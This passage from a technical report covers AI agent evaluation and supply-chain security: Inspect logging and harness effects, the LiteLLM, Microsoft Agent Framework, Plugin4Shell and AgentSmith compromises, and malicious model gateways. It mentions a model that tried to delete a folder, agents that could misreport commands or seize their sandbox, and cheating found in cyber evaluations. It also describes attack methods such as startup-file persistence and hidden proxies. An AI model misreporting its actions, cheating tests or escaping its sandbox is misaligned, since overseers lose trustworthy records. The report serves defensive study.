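6. The scorer runs the program, gets £120 and marks the attempt correct. Inspect stores the score in the log.

Inspect's log contains both of the model's replies from step 4, but the agent's history contains only the second, so someone who read only the history would not learn that the model had tried to delete the folder. The policy may also have improved the score, because without it the agent might have deleted the invoices and failed.

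Some parts of Inspect's log are more reliable than others. Inspect makes the model calls itself, so it records them directly. It also runs and records any tools that the evaluator supplies through the bridge, and normally runs one only if the model proposed exactly that call. But the agent runs its own shell commands, and the log's only evidence of them comes from the agent's later requests. AISI warns that an agent can misreport these commands, and that a capable model may gain full control of its sandbox and interfere with the replies the agent receives.

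AISI recommends using an agent built in Inspect to get a reliable record of tool calls, because Inspect runs that agent's tools itself. But the evaluator would then no longer be testing the product that people use, and the scorer would still depend on files that the model can change. In this example, a program that always printed "£120" without calculating anything would also pass.

### A score for the model and harness together

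The invoice test measures the model, the agent's prompts and tools, and Inspect's settings all at once. To find out how much the harness matters, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in each of seven harnesses on the same 274 tasks, such as updating business records or repairing software. They divided each task into modules and scored task *i* as

*Q*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ

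Here *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the agent completed module *j* and 0 otherwise, and the weights *w*ᵢⱼ sum to 1. The factor *g*ᵢ is normally 1, but becomes 0 if the agent did something prohibited, such as disclosing sensitive data. An agent that completed every module except a report worth 0.21 would score 0.79.

For nine of the models, the average score differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points out of 100 between the best and worst harness. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points. The choice of harness could also reverse a ranking.

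| Model | Score in Claude Code | Score in OpenCode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.7 | 69.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 60.0 | 69.5 |

Someone who tested these two models only in Claude Code would conclude that DeepSeek's was much better, but the two are about equal in OpenCode. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once per task, so the half-point difference in OpenCode means little.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a much smaller effect on 642 programming tasks, with three models in three harnesses. For two of the models, only one of the six comparisons between harnesses showed a significant difference, of 1.7 points. Across all runs, the task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The harness had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

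The studies used different tasks, which may explain much of the disagreement. One harness in the programming study had only a shell tool, which was apparently enough for most of the work, whereas many tasks in *Harness-Bench* require an agent to keep several files and records consistent. The percentages also depend on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. If the models are similar in ability, the choice of model will explain little of the variation. Average scores can also hide differences between harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the harness can alter which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score.

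Mistakes in a harness can also lower a score. In the programming study, two harnesses gave agents a different version of Node (a program that runs JavaScript) than the grader used. In 13 trials, the grader crashed after an agent rebuilt a component. These trials counted against the agents, although the test setup was at fault.

Results from small tests also vary by chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test with 15 retail customer-service tasks. Changing the harness lowered one model's success rate by as much as 27 percentage points, or four tasks. But when the researchers repeated an unchanged test of another model, its success rate rose from 73% to 87%, or two tasks. A single run of so few tasks is therefore weak evidence of the size of a harness's effect.

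### A setup error in a cyber test

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, succeeded in every run they completed (11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

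AISI also disclosed that a configuration error had given the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models had no login credentials, but started as though they already had a foothold in the network. The results are therefore weaker evidence that the models could have broken in from outside. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the comparison between the models is still useful.

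The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately. Other features of the test may also have made the models look less capable than they are. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that, according to AISI, a better harness or a larger budget could improve the results. Readers could not have discovered the configuration error from the success rates alone.

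### Checking a published result

To check a result, a reader needs to know the versions of both the testing framework and the agent. AISI released 11 versions of Inspect between 6 and 31 October 2026. One fixed two scorers that could give a perfect mark when Inspect's standardising of the text left the correct answer blank. Another changed the order of text and images in some prompts, and AISI warned that baseline scores might shift. Meridian Labs' *Codex CLI*, the guide to a package that runs Codex in Inspect, says the package downloads the current stable version of Codex by default, so the same test might use a different version of the agent a month later.

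The reader also needs the settings, such as which models handled the agent's requests, which tools the evaluator granted, and the limits on time and tokens. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears. Because filters, hooks and approvers are code, the evaluator would have to publish that code for others to repeat a test exactly. The evaluator would also have to list the installed packages, since any of them could have added a hook.

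Full logs let a reader look for rejected commands, missing tools and grader crashes. They can also help reveal cheating, which AISI reported in July 2026 finding in all of its cyber capability evaluations. But even full logs can contain mistakes. Until a fix on 25 October, an agent that edited an earlier message could also change Inspect's logged copy of what the model had received or returned. A tamper-evident log, which reveals later alterations, would probably not have caught this if the text was already wrong when Inspect stored it.

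Evaluators cannot always publish full logs. Those from Zero Energy, for example, could help attackers break into similar networks, so an outside auditor might have to examine them in private.

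## The LiteLLM and Microsoft Agent Framework package compromises

Developers usually install agent frameworks, gateways and guardrails as packages. Most Python packages come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site. Someone who can publish a new version of a package there can run code on the machines that install it, without registering a hook or passing the project's code review. In 2026, attackers did this to the gateway LiteLLM in March and October, and to Microsoft's Agent Framework in November.

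LiteLLM gives programs a single interface to many companies' models. A company can run it as a gateway, and developers can build it into other software as a library. It typically gets about 15–20 million installs a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Microsoft's `agent-framework` is a small package that installs the framework's separate parts. It gets about 41,000 downloads a week, according to Read's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (2026).

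| | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Microsoft, November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 | 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 |
| First upload (UTC) | 24 March, 10:39 | 21 October, about 11:40 | 17 November, 20:35 |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 1 hour 45 minutes | About 45 minutes |
| How the attacker could publish | A credential stolen through a security scanner | Credentials stolen after LiteLLM exposed a key | Not confirmed |

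### How the attackers were able to publish

The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source tool that scans software for known security flaws. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, a group called TeamPCP published a malicious release of Trivy on 19 March. LiteLLM's build system, which tests the code and publishes new versions, ran Trivy as a routine check.

*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), describes three weaknesses in that system. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to an exact version, so the system could fetch the malicious release. Every step ran in one shared environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Trivy did not need those credentials, but Dholakia and Jaff believe that the malicious release read them and sent them to the attackers, who then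 uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. The malicious code in those versions was never in the main branch of LiteLLM's source code, so reviewing that branch would not have revealed it.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to a mistake at LiteLLM. On 27 May, a file in a public repository exposed the master key to an experimental agent platform. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the platform, which stored a credential belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The platform's agents needed a credential to propose code changes, but this one gave control of every LiteLLM repository. The attacker used it to steal two engineers' credentials. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM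 Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) independently dates the theft of secrets from LiteLLM's repository to 10 October.

LiteLLM normally required a special account, tied to a device in its office, to approve each release. Earlier that week, the team had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's credential to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's credential would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway. LiteLLM's own system then "built, signed and published" the malicious version, as LiteLLM later wrote, so the signature was genuine.

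Nobody has confirmed the cause of the Microsoft compromise. Read found no matching release or malicious code in Microsoft's repository, which suggests that someone built the first malicious version elsewhere and uploaded it directly. SafeDep suspects that a second maintainer account on the package, created on the day of the attack, uploaded both malicious versions (*Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI*, 2026). As of 18 November, neither PyPI nor Microsoft had released the records that would settle this, and it was unclear how the account had obtained permission to publish.

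Microsoft has made few public statements. It told The Register, a technology news site, that it had "made some repositories private while we investigate malicious content", according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026). The Register suggested that an attacker had taken over an administrator's GitHub account, but no one else has confirmed this. In *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, Taylor (2026) apologised on 25 November for the repository's absence and called it "a necessary precaution".

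Cornelißen (2026) reported in *ONNX Runtime ist von GitHub verschwunden* that Microsoft's repositories for ONNX Runtime, which runs AI models, disappeared on the evening of the attack. The timing suggests a connection, but neither Microsoft nor the researchers who studied the malware have linked the repositories to it.

### Exposure and reach

Sources differ on how long the March versions of LiteLLM were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and G DATA's *LiteLLM in the crosshairs* (2026) repeated that figure in August. BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes* reports 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads.

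PyPI's figures are the most credible because PyPI runs the index and quarantined the packages. It received the first user report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, so a 40-minute exposure would mean that it acted well before the first report. LiteLLM's own notice advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems. A company that relied on the 40-minute figure might wrongly clear a machine that installed LiteLLM at noon.

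PyPI also used the download count to estimate that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs did not specify an older version and so automatically took the newest one. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, and the malicious versions got roughly 780.

In August, OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, gave a larger estimate of more than 2,500 affected organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. The text is AI-generated and does not identify who made the estimate. The pipeline count is far higher than PyPI's download count, so it may include pipelines that shared a saved copy or merely depended on LiteLLM. The estimate is weak evidence of how many organisations lost credentials.

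The Microsoft compromise was much smaller. The attacker uploaded version 1.26.2 of the package 33 minutes after 1.26.1, which PyPI had already removed. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts the final removal at roughly 21:20 UTC, and Read found both versions gone by 21:30. The package averages about four downloads a minute, so it would get around 180 in 45 minutes, including some of older versions.

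Read also confirmed that the attacker's collection address had captured at most 50 requests. The malicious code could send a request each time Python started, so several may have come from the same machine. There were probably dozens of victims at most, though a single build server can hold credentials for a whole company.

In March, many LiteLLM users were protected because the official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway with the software it needs, pinned its dependencies to fixed versions and did not contain the malicious code. In October, the attacker also published malicious Docker images, which stayed available for about 2 hours 40 minutes. Companies that the official image had protected in March could therefore have been exposed.

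Pinning one package does not necessarily pin the packages it installs. SafeDep found that the new maintainer account could also publish four packages that come with `agent-framework`, and that the clean version, 1.26.0, accepts a range of versions of each. As long as the account kept its access, a developer who pinned 1.26.0 could still have received a malicious version of one of them. As of 18 November, SafeDep had found no new releases of the four packages.

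### Code that runs at every Python start

Installing a package normally just copies its files to the machine. Its code runs later, when a program imports it, that is, asks Python to load it. According to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the malicious code in 1.82.7, one of the March versions of LiteLLM, ran when a program imported the gateway module.

The other malicious versions ran their code whenever anyone used Python in the environment where they were installed, even for something unrelated that never imported the package. They did this by putting code in certain configuration files that Python reads when it starts, in the folder that holds its installed packages. These files help Python find modules, but they can also contain code, which Python executes before it runs the program.

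Suppose a company runs a LangChain agent with a redactor that removes customers' email addresses. An engineer installs `agent-framework` in the same environment to try it out.

1. The installer downloads a malicious version. The engineer gets busy and never uses it.
2. PyPI removes the malicious version from its site, but the copy on the company's machine remains.
3. The next morning, the company restarts its LangChain agent. Python reads its startup files and runs the attacker's code.
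4. Python loads LangChain and the redactor.
5. A customer sends a question, and the redactor checks it.

The attacker's code runs in the same process as the redactor and starts before the redactor loads. Like hostile middleware, it could change the redactor or copy a message before the redactor receives it. A search of the agent's code would find no mention of `agent-framework`.

The malware in the Microsoft compromise normally moved to a separate process, which was enough to copy credentials, but Python's design would have allowed it to stay in the agent's process. A guardrail on another machine would be better protected, but malicious code in the agent's process could still change messages before the harness sent them to the guardrail, or change the answers it returned.

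### What the attackers took

All three attacks aimed to steal credentials. LiteLLM reports that the March malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and secrets in environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts). The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to a server not connected to LiteLLM.

*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the October version also collected passwords saved in browsers, credentials for AI development tools, and the model providers' keys from the gateway's database. A gateway keeps these keys off developers' machines but gathers them in one place. Jensen and Wang examined the attacker's activity in LiteLLM's other internal systems and found that the attacker had mainly been looking for keys to AI models.

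The malware in the Microsoft compromise mainly targeted Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and build systems. According to Read, it copied credential files and secrets from other running programs. It also requested new access tokens, which are temporary credentials, from Azure. KBY Technologies reports that the security company JFrog found an error in one type of request that would have made it fail. KBY also says that another company, StepSecurity, had not confirmed that Azure issued any tokens.

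Stolen credentials can cause damage later and elsewhere. Three days after the March attack on LiteLLM, TeamPCP appears to have used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of telnyx, another Python package, according to Akamai. Akamai also reports that the ransomware group Vect announced a partnership with TeamPCP, which increased the danger for companies that had not yet replaced their credentials.

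Credentials can also leak from a gateway without an attacker. Six days before the March attack, LiteLLM reported a bug in how it logged guardrail results. If a custom guardrail returned the whole request, LiteLLM could record the request's secret headers, including API keys, where administrators and anyone with access to the monitoring system could read them.

### Stealing credentials and rewriting context

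None of the technical reports on the three attacks describes altered prompts, context or tool calls. Digital Applied's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, a marketing blog post, states that the March malware "intercepted model traffic", but neither LiteLLM's nor PyPI's report supports this. Malware can also intercept traffic without altering it.

The attackers could have rewritten messages. The March versions of LiteLLM had malicious code in the gateway module that handles requests and replies. In an agent built with Microsoft's framework, the malicious startup code ran in the same process that would later assemble the model's input and carry out its tool calls.

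The evidence that they didn't is stronger for March and November than for October. Researchers could read the malicious packages and work out what they were built to do. But *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that the October version also installed a backdoor, and LiteLLM says the malware loaded tools for running code remotely. An attacker could have used these to run more code on particular machines, and analyzing the package alone would not reveal what that code did.

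Suppose an office uses an agent to order printer paper. If an attacker steals the agent's model provider key, the paper still arrives, but the office may later receive a large bill for the attacker's use of the model. If an attacker instead changes the delivery address in the tool call, the paper goes to the wrong place, even though the key remains secret and the model bill looks normal.

| | Stealing credentials | Rewriting context |
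| --- | --- | --- |
| What the attacker needs | One successful copy | Control of the message path for as long as the changes continue |
| Immediate effect on the agent | Usually none | Wrong information or different actions |
| Where to look for evidence | Network records, sign-in records and bills | Differences between records from before and after the change |
| Repair | Cancel the credentials and check how the attacker used them | Remove the code and review what the agent did while it was present |

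A short exposure limits an attacker's ability to rewrite an agent's messages more than it limits the theft of keys. Malware can copy a key in seconds, and the attacker can then use it until the owner cancels it. LiteLLM, for example, left a master key active from May to October. To change an agent's messages for a week, the attacker needs to control some point on the path those messages take for the whole week.

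Stolen credentials can provide that control. A provider's key alone would let an attacker use the model at the owner's expense, but not change the owner's conversations. An administrator's key to a gateway might let the attacker redirect its traffic, and a publishing credential lets the attacker distribute new code to everyone who updates. A company that finds a credential stealer should therefore check whether someone has since used the stolen credentials to change its agents, gateways or packages.

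Rewriting may also take longer to notice. From 4 to 10 July 2026, a bug in two versions of LiteLLM moved system messages to a different part of the request when Claude Code reached its model through one of Amazon's cloud services. This stopped the provider from reusing earlier processing. According to LiteLLM, the replies were still correct, but the affected customers who reported the problem were spending two to three times as much each day. The only symptoms were the higher bills and the lower rate of reuse. A malicious change designed to affect only a few messages might cause neither.

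### Detection and repair

A flaw in the malware helped reveal the March attack. BestHub reports that a plugin for Cursor, a code editor, automatically downloaded LiteLLM onto the computer of Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch. The flaw caused the malware to start about 11,000 Python processes, which exhausted the computer's memory. McMahon investigated the crash with Claude Code and published the findings. PyPI received 13 user reports in total and quarantined the packages 1 hour 12 minutes after the first.

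Jensen and Wang write that LiteLLM learned of the malicious October release about 80 minutes after publication. In November, SafeDep flagged the first malicious Microsoft version after 22 minutes and the second after 4, using automated code analysis that didn't depend on a victim reporting a problem. PyPI's removal of the first version stopped further downloads of it, but the attacker could still publish.

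After the March attack, LiteLLM replaced its publishing credentials, paused releases and hired Google's security company Mandiant to investigate. Its staff and an outside company, Veria Labs, checked the previous 20 releases and found no sign of the malware. On 30 March, LiteLLM released a clean version, 1.83.0, from a new build system that separates tests, security scans and publishing. It also adopted short-lived publishing credentials, which are much less useful if stolen.

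These changes addressed the weaknesses that the March attackers had used. They did not prevent the October attack, because a key that LiteLLM had forgotten to revoke led to a credential that could override the release controls. In response, LiteLLM removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was confident was safe, and began replacing every credential for its internal systems and suppliers. It has since changed how it signs releases, but a signature proves only which system produced a release, not whether an attacker controlled that system.

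Updating the package is not enough for a company that installed one of the malicious versions. LiteLLM advises replacing every credential on the affected machine. KBY Technologies, citing JFrog, reports that Python's usual uninstall command runs the malicious code again because it starts Python. It also relays the Cloud Security Alliance's advice to use a removal tool that does not trigger the code. Rebuilding the environment from a clean copy, where possible, avoids the problem.

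PyPI recommends reducing the risk of installing such a package by using lock files, which record the exact version and a digital fingerprint of every package a project uses. It also recommends a dependency cooldown, which tells the installer to ignore versions released within, for example, the last three days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked all five malicious versions, because PyPI removed each one within hours.

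However, a cooldown can also delay an urgent security fix. PyPI suggests scanning for known flaws so that these fixes can skip the wait, which some update tools already allow by default. Cooldowns also depend on someone finding the malware within the three days. Automated scanners make that more likely, but malicious code that changed a few tool calls, without stealing files or crashing machines, might still go undetected.

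## Flaws in how plugins and shared agents are installed

A lock file protects a project only if the installer compares each package it downloads with the recorded fingerprint. Coding agents have a similar safeguard for plugins, called pinning. In September 2026, researchers reported that four popular coding agents skipped this comparison, a flaw they named Plugin4Shell. An older flaw, AgentSmith, affected a public library where LangChain's users share prompts and agents. A shared agent could include settings that sent a user's messages through a stranger's server.

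### How a plugin marketplace works

A marketplace is a catalogue that lists plugins and where to fetch each one. Each plugin's code is often stored elsewhere. Anthropic lets a Claude Code catalogue point to a code repository on any host, a zip file, a package, or a command that produces the plugin on the user's machine.

A plugin typically goes through these steps:

1. The author submits the plugin to a marketplace. Anthropic maintains an official one for Claude Code, and anyone can create another.
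2. The marketplace's operator reviews the plugin. For its separate community marketplace, Anthropic uses automated validation and safety screening.
3. The operator pins the plugin to the reviewed version by adding a commit hash to the catalogue. This 40-character code identifies one exact snapshot of the repository.
4. A user installs the plugin, and the agent fetches the pinned version.
5. The author releases a new version. The operator can review it before changing the pin, and users' agents then install the update.

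Some plugins are not pinned to a specific version. The software company Red Hat (2026) warns that the installer then takes whatever is in the repository at that moment, so a single malicious change reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterward.

According to Rubinlake's *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial*, Claude Code automatically updates plugins from official marketplaces by default, but not those from third-party or local ones. Administrators can change these defaults. Automatic updates deliver security fixes quickly but leave less time for someone to notice a bad release, the problem PyPI's suggested cooldown addresses.

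One plugin may soon reach users of several agents. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that on 6 August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and two other companies published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common format for packaging skills and MCP settings. The format would save plugin authors work, but it could also let a hostile update spread further.

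### Four agents that did not verify the pin

AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, describes the same design error in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the pinned version of a plugin but did not check that the files it received matched the pin. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore get different code installed, which would run with all of the user's permissions.

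Suppose a company reviews a code-formatting plugin, finds it harmless and pins that version. An attacker later takes over the plugin's repository and exploits the flaw. The agent installs the attacker's code but still reports the pinned version. The company's security team would find nothing wrong if it reread the version it approved. It would have to examine the files on a developer's machine to discover the change.

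The marketplace's operator could not fully solve this problem because the agent does the fetching. The agent has to compare what it received with the pin and stop if they differ. Constantin (2026), in a news report also titled *Plugin4Shell*, describes the fix as one line of code.

AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), published in early October, compares AIR's account with the vendors' pages.

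| Agent | Vendor's response | Fixed version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed its fix to AIR on 17 June | 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI released a fix, which AIR verified on 12 August | 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub says the flaw does not affect Copilot | None reported |
| Gemini CLI | Google told AIR on 4 August that it would not patch a product it was retiring | None planned |

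Google recommends that users of Gemini CLI move to its replacement, Antigravity. Any copy of Gemini CLI left on an old laptop or build server will still have the flaw.

According to Pixel Magazine's *Falha 0-click em agentes de código IA expõe plugins a ataque total* (2026), a GitHub spokesperson told The Register that a restriction on GitHub's site already prevents the attack on Copilot. AIR replied that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere, where the restriction does not apply. AIR has the better argument, since a safeguard on one host cannot replace a check in the agent. Digital Matters notes that GitHub's reference for Copilot's command-line version describes pinned plugins as unaffected by later changes in the repository.

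AIR sells security products for agents, so it has an interest in making the flaw sound serious. Its headline refers to millions of affected agents, but an attacker could reach only those with a plugin whose repository the attacker controlled. AIR also calls the attack "zero-click", meaning that the victim does nothing, which is true only when the agent updates plugins automatically. The existence of the flaw is still well supported, because OpenAI's public changelog for version 0.146.0 includes "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts", which refers to checking the commit hash.

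Gaining control of a repository may not be hard. An author can turn hostile, have their account stolen, or hand the project to someone else. AIR reports that takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills affected 134,000 agents. In another experiment, a malicious skill that AIR published reached more than 26,000 agents.

Sakis (2026), a German article on Plugin4Shell, cites The Register as saying that no real attack using the flaw was known by 21 September. This is only weak evidence that none took place, because an affected agent would have reported a normal installation.

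### Repairs that users may not have known about

The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 cover matters such as dropped connections and scrolling but omit the repair, so an administrator reading them would have found no security reason to update. Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the four vendors, and no entry for the flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

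One possible reason for Anthropic to say nothing in June was that the other three agents still had the flaw, and a clear description could have helped attackers find it. That reason became much weaker once AIR published the details in September.

Most users of Claude Code and Codex probably have the fix already, because both programs normally update themselves. Sakis notes that Claude Code had reached version 2.1.278 by 21 September. Users who pinned the agent to an older version are the most likely to remain exposed. Pinning protects them from a bad new release, but it also preserves old flaws, including this one in how plugins are pinned.

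### AgentSmith and the settings inside a shared agent

AgentSmith affected the Prompt Hub, a public library in LangChain's LangSmith service where people can try agents that others have shared. Developers can also use LangSmith to test a prompt on any model that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, by giving the address of a server that provides the model.

Noma Security found that a shared agent could already contain such an address. Anyone who tried the agent then sent their prompts, documents, images, voice recordings and API keys to a server chosen by the agent's author (The Hacker News, 2025). If a company copied the agent into its own account, the setting was copied too, and the company's messages would keep going to that server without any sign of a problem.

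Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data* reports that the server could also alter the model's replies. The shared agent thus gave its author a gateway between the user and the model. Many developers choose to use such a gateway, but here the user didn't know there was one.

Noma told LangChain about the flaw on 29 October 2024, and LangChain deployed a fix on 6 November. Noma published its findings in June 2025 and rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity. LangChain added a warning for users who try to copy an agent with a custom proxy, and a permanent banner on the agent's description page. Noma and LangChain found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. According to LangChain, it affected only public sharing, not private agents or the rest of the platform.

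AIR calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem. That claim is hard to reconcile with AgentSmith, which had shown more than a year earlier how a public library could distribute a harmful agent.

Verifying a pin would not have prevented AgentSmith, because the user received exactly what the author had published. The user needed to know what the agent contained. LangChain's warning gives part of this information, but the user still has to judge whether the proxy is legitimate. LangChain could not treat every custom proxy as an attack, because a company might have good reasons to share an agent that uses its own gateway.

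### Prompts as executable configuration

A related problem appeared in LangSmith's client software, which developers use to download prompts into their own programs. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45134* (2026) dates the advisory to 13 May 2026. Besides text, a downloaded prompt can specify a model, set the address that receives the requests, and create software components with settings chosen by the prompt's author.

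Earlier versions of LangSmith did not distinguish a stranger's public prompt from one belonging to the developer's own organisation. LangSmith now blocks downloads of public prompts unless the developer sets `dangerously_pull_public_prompt`. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026) advises developers to set this option only after reviewing the prompt's contents, and to treat prompts as "executable configuration rather than plain text".

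This is stronger than a warning banner, because the download fails until someone makes a decision. But the option is a true-or-false value and does not record which contents the developer reviewed. If the program always downloads the latest version, the prompt's author could change the prompt later while the option stays on. A developer who has reviewed one version should save a copy of it or request that exact version each time.

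The restriction also does not cover prompts from the developer's own organisation. OSV warns that someone with a stolen LangSmith key or a colleague's account could replace one of these prompts with one that redirects the organisation's traffic. It recommends reviewing changes to prompts in the same way as changes to code.

### What a user agrees to

A user who installs a plugin usually approves all of its parts at once. A skill can run a command, the command can start a script, and the script can contact an MCP server. Red Hat points out that the user agrees to none of these separately, although each part has all of the user's permissions.

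Approval could mean at least three different things.

| What the user approves | When the agent asks again | What can change without a new question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The plugin, by name | Never | Everything in it |
| One exact version | At every update | Nothing, if the agent verifies the files |
| Each hook | When a hook is new or different | Skills, tools and instructions |

Approving a plugin by name may be reasonable when it comes from the company that makes the agent. It is riskier for a stranger's plugin, even one that passed a careful review, because the review covered only the version that existed at the time.

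Even with a pin, users still need to decide whether they want an update. The pin lets the marketplace's operator choose which version users receive, but the operator may approve an update that a particular user would not want. For example, a code-formatting plugin might add a hook that sends every command to the plugin author's server to collect usage statistics. The operator might find this acceptable even if a bank that uses the plugin does not.

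### Asking again when hooks change

Harnesses have good reason to ask for the user's approval again when a plugin update adds hooks, because they run hooks without waiting for the model to choose them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* that all seven harnesses they tested could run hooks that a later plugin update had added. The researchers have informed the vendors.

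OpenAI documents that Codex users must review the exact definition of a command hook before it can run. Codex stores a fingerprint of the approved definition, and if an update adds or changes a hook, Codex skips that hook until the user reviews it. The rule covers hooks from plugins, but not those that a company's administrators manage centrally. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Hooks After GA* that OpenAI added this fingerprint-based approval soon after Codex hooks became generally available on 14 May 2026.

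OpenAI's documentation describes how the review should work but doesn't prove that it always works that way. GitHub's documentation also described pinned plugins as safe from later changes. Outside researchers would need to test such a review regularly, as AIR did with pinning. An approval should also cover any script that the hook runs.

The review itself can cause a security check to fail open. If a company distributed its delete check in a plugin and later improved it, Codex would skip the new version on each machine until someone approved it. Aident's *Codex Desktop Project Hooks Not Running* describes a similar problem in Codex's desktop application, which silently skipped a project's hook even though the user had trusted the project. The user had to open the command-line version to approve the hook. Codex has a single option that turns off the review, but Aident warns against leaving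 it off permanently to solve this problem.

An agent could instead keep the old version of the whole plugin until the user had reviewed the new one. The old delete check would then keep running, but any flaw the update was meant to fix would also remain, so the agent would need to tell the user clearly that an update was waiting.

How often the agent asks depends mostly on which changes trigger a request. Suppose a company's 200 developers all have the same ten plugins, each plugin is updated monthly, and one update in ten adds or changes a hook.

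| Rule | Questions per developer each year | Questions across the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask at every update | 120 | 24,000 |
| Ask only when hooks change | 12 | 2,400 |
| One team reviews changed hooks for everyone | 0 | 12 |

A developer who gets 120 questions a year, nearly all about harmless changes, will probably start approving them without reading. Twelve questions a year are easier to take seriously, especially if each one describes the change in plain words, such as "this plugin will now run a command before every tool call". But few developers could judge the command itself, and an attacker gets in if just one of the 200 approves a malicious change.

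For a company, the central team is the best choice, because it can spend an hour on each of the 12 reviews and still do far less work than 200 people answering separately. The team would need to limit which plugins and hooks developers can add themselves, and Claude Code's managed settings make this possible. People who work alone have no such team, so their agent would have to ask them whenever a plugin's hooks change. They can reduce the number of questions by removing plugins they no longer use.

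## Third-party gateways measured in use

Third-party gateways are servers that developers choose to use, unlike the hidden proxies that AgentSmith made possible. They offer access to several companies' models through one account, often below the official price, and some serve regions where a model's provider does not sell directly. In 2026, two research teams tested gateways open to the public. A third team built its own gateway to measure how coding agents respond to altered replies.

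### Malicious code from 9 of 428 gateways

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid gateways from online marketplaces and shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley (2026) describes the procedure for each gateway in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*.

1. The researchers registered an account.
2. They ran a coding agent through the gateway in a sandbox. Its tasks normally lead to shell commands, package installations and file changes.
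3. They executed every tool call that came back and monitored the sandbox for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes.
4. A separate AI agent reviewed the suspicious runs and classified them as harmless, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

A gateway was counted as injecting malicious code only if it changed a tool call so that the call ran a command or installed a package that an attacker controlled.

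The researchers also sent canary credentials through the gateways. These are working keys that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use is evidence that someone copied the key. Most were for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and one gave access to a small amount of cryptocurrency.

| Result | Paid gateways (28) | Free gateways (400) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
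| Injected it only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Someone used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Someone took the planted cryptocurrency | 0 | 1 |

These counts are minimums. Two of the gateways injected code only under certain conditions, and others may have been set to do so under conditions that the tests never met. The credential test also misses anyone who copied a key but did not use it.

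Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that all 17 AWS cases came from free gateways. This is weak evidence that paid gateways protect credentials better. If paid gateways had the same rate as free ones, about 4%, a sample of 28 paid gateways would still have a 30% chance of containing no cases.

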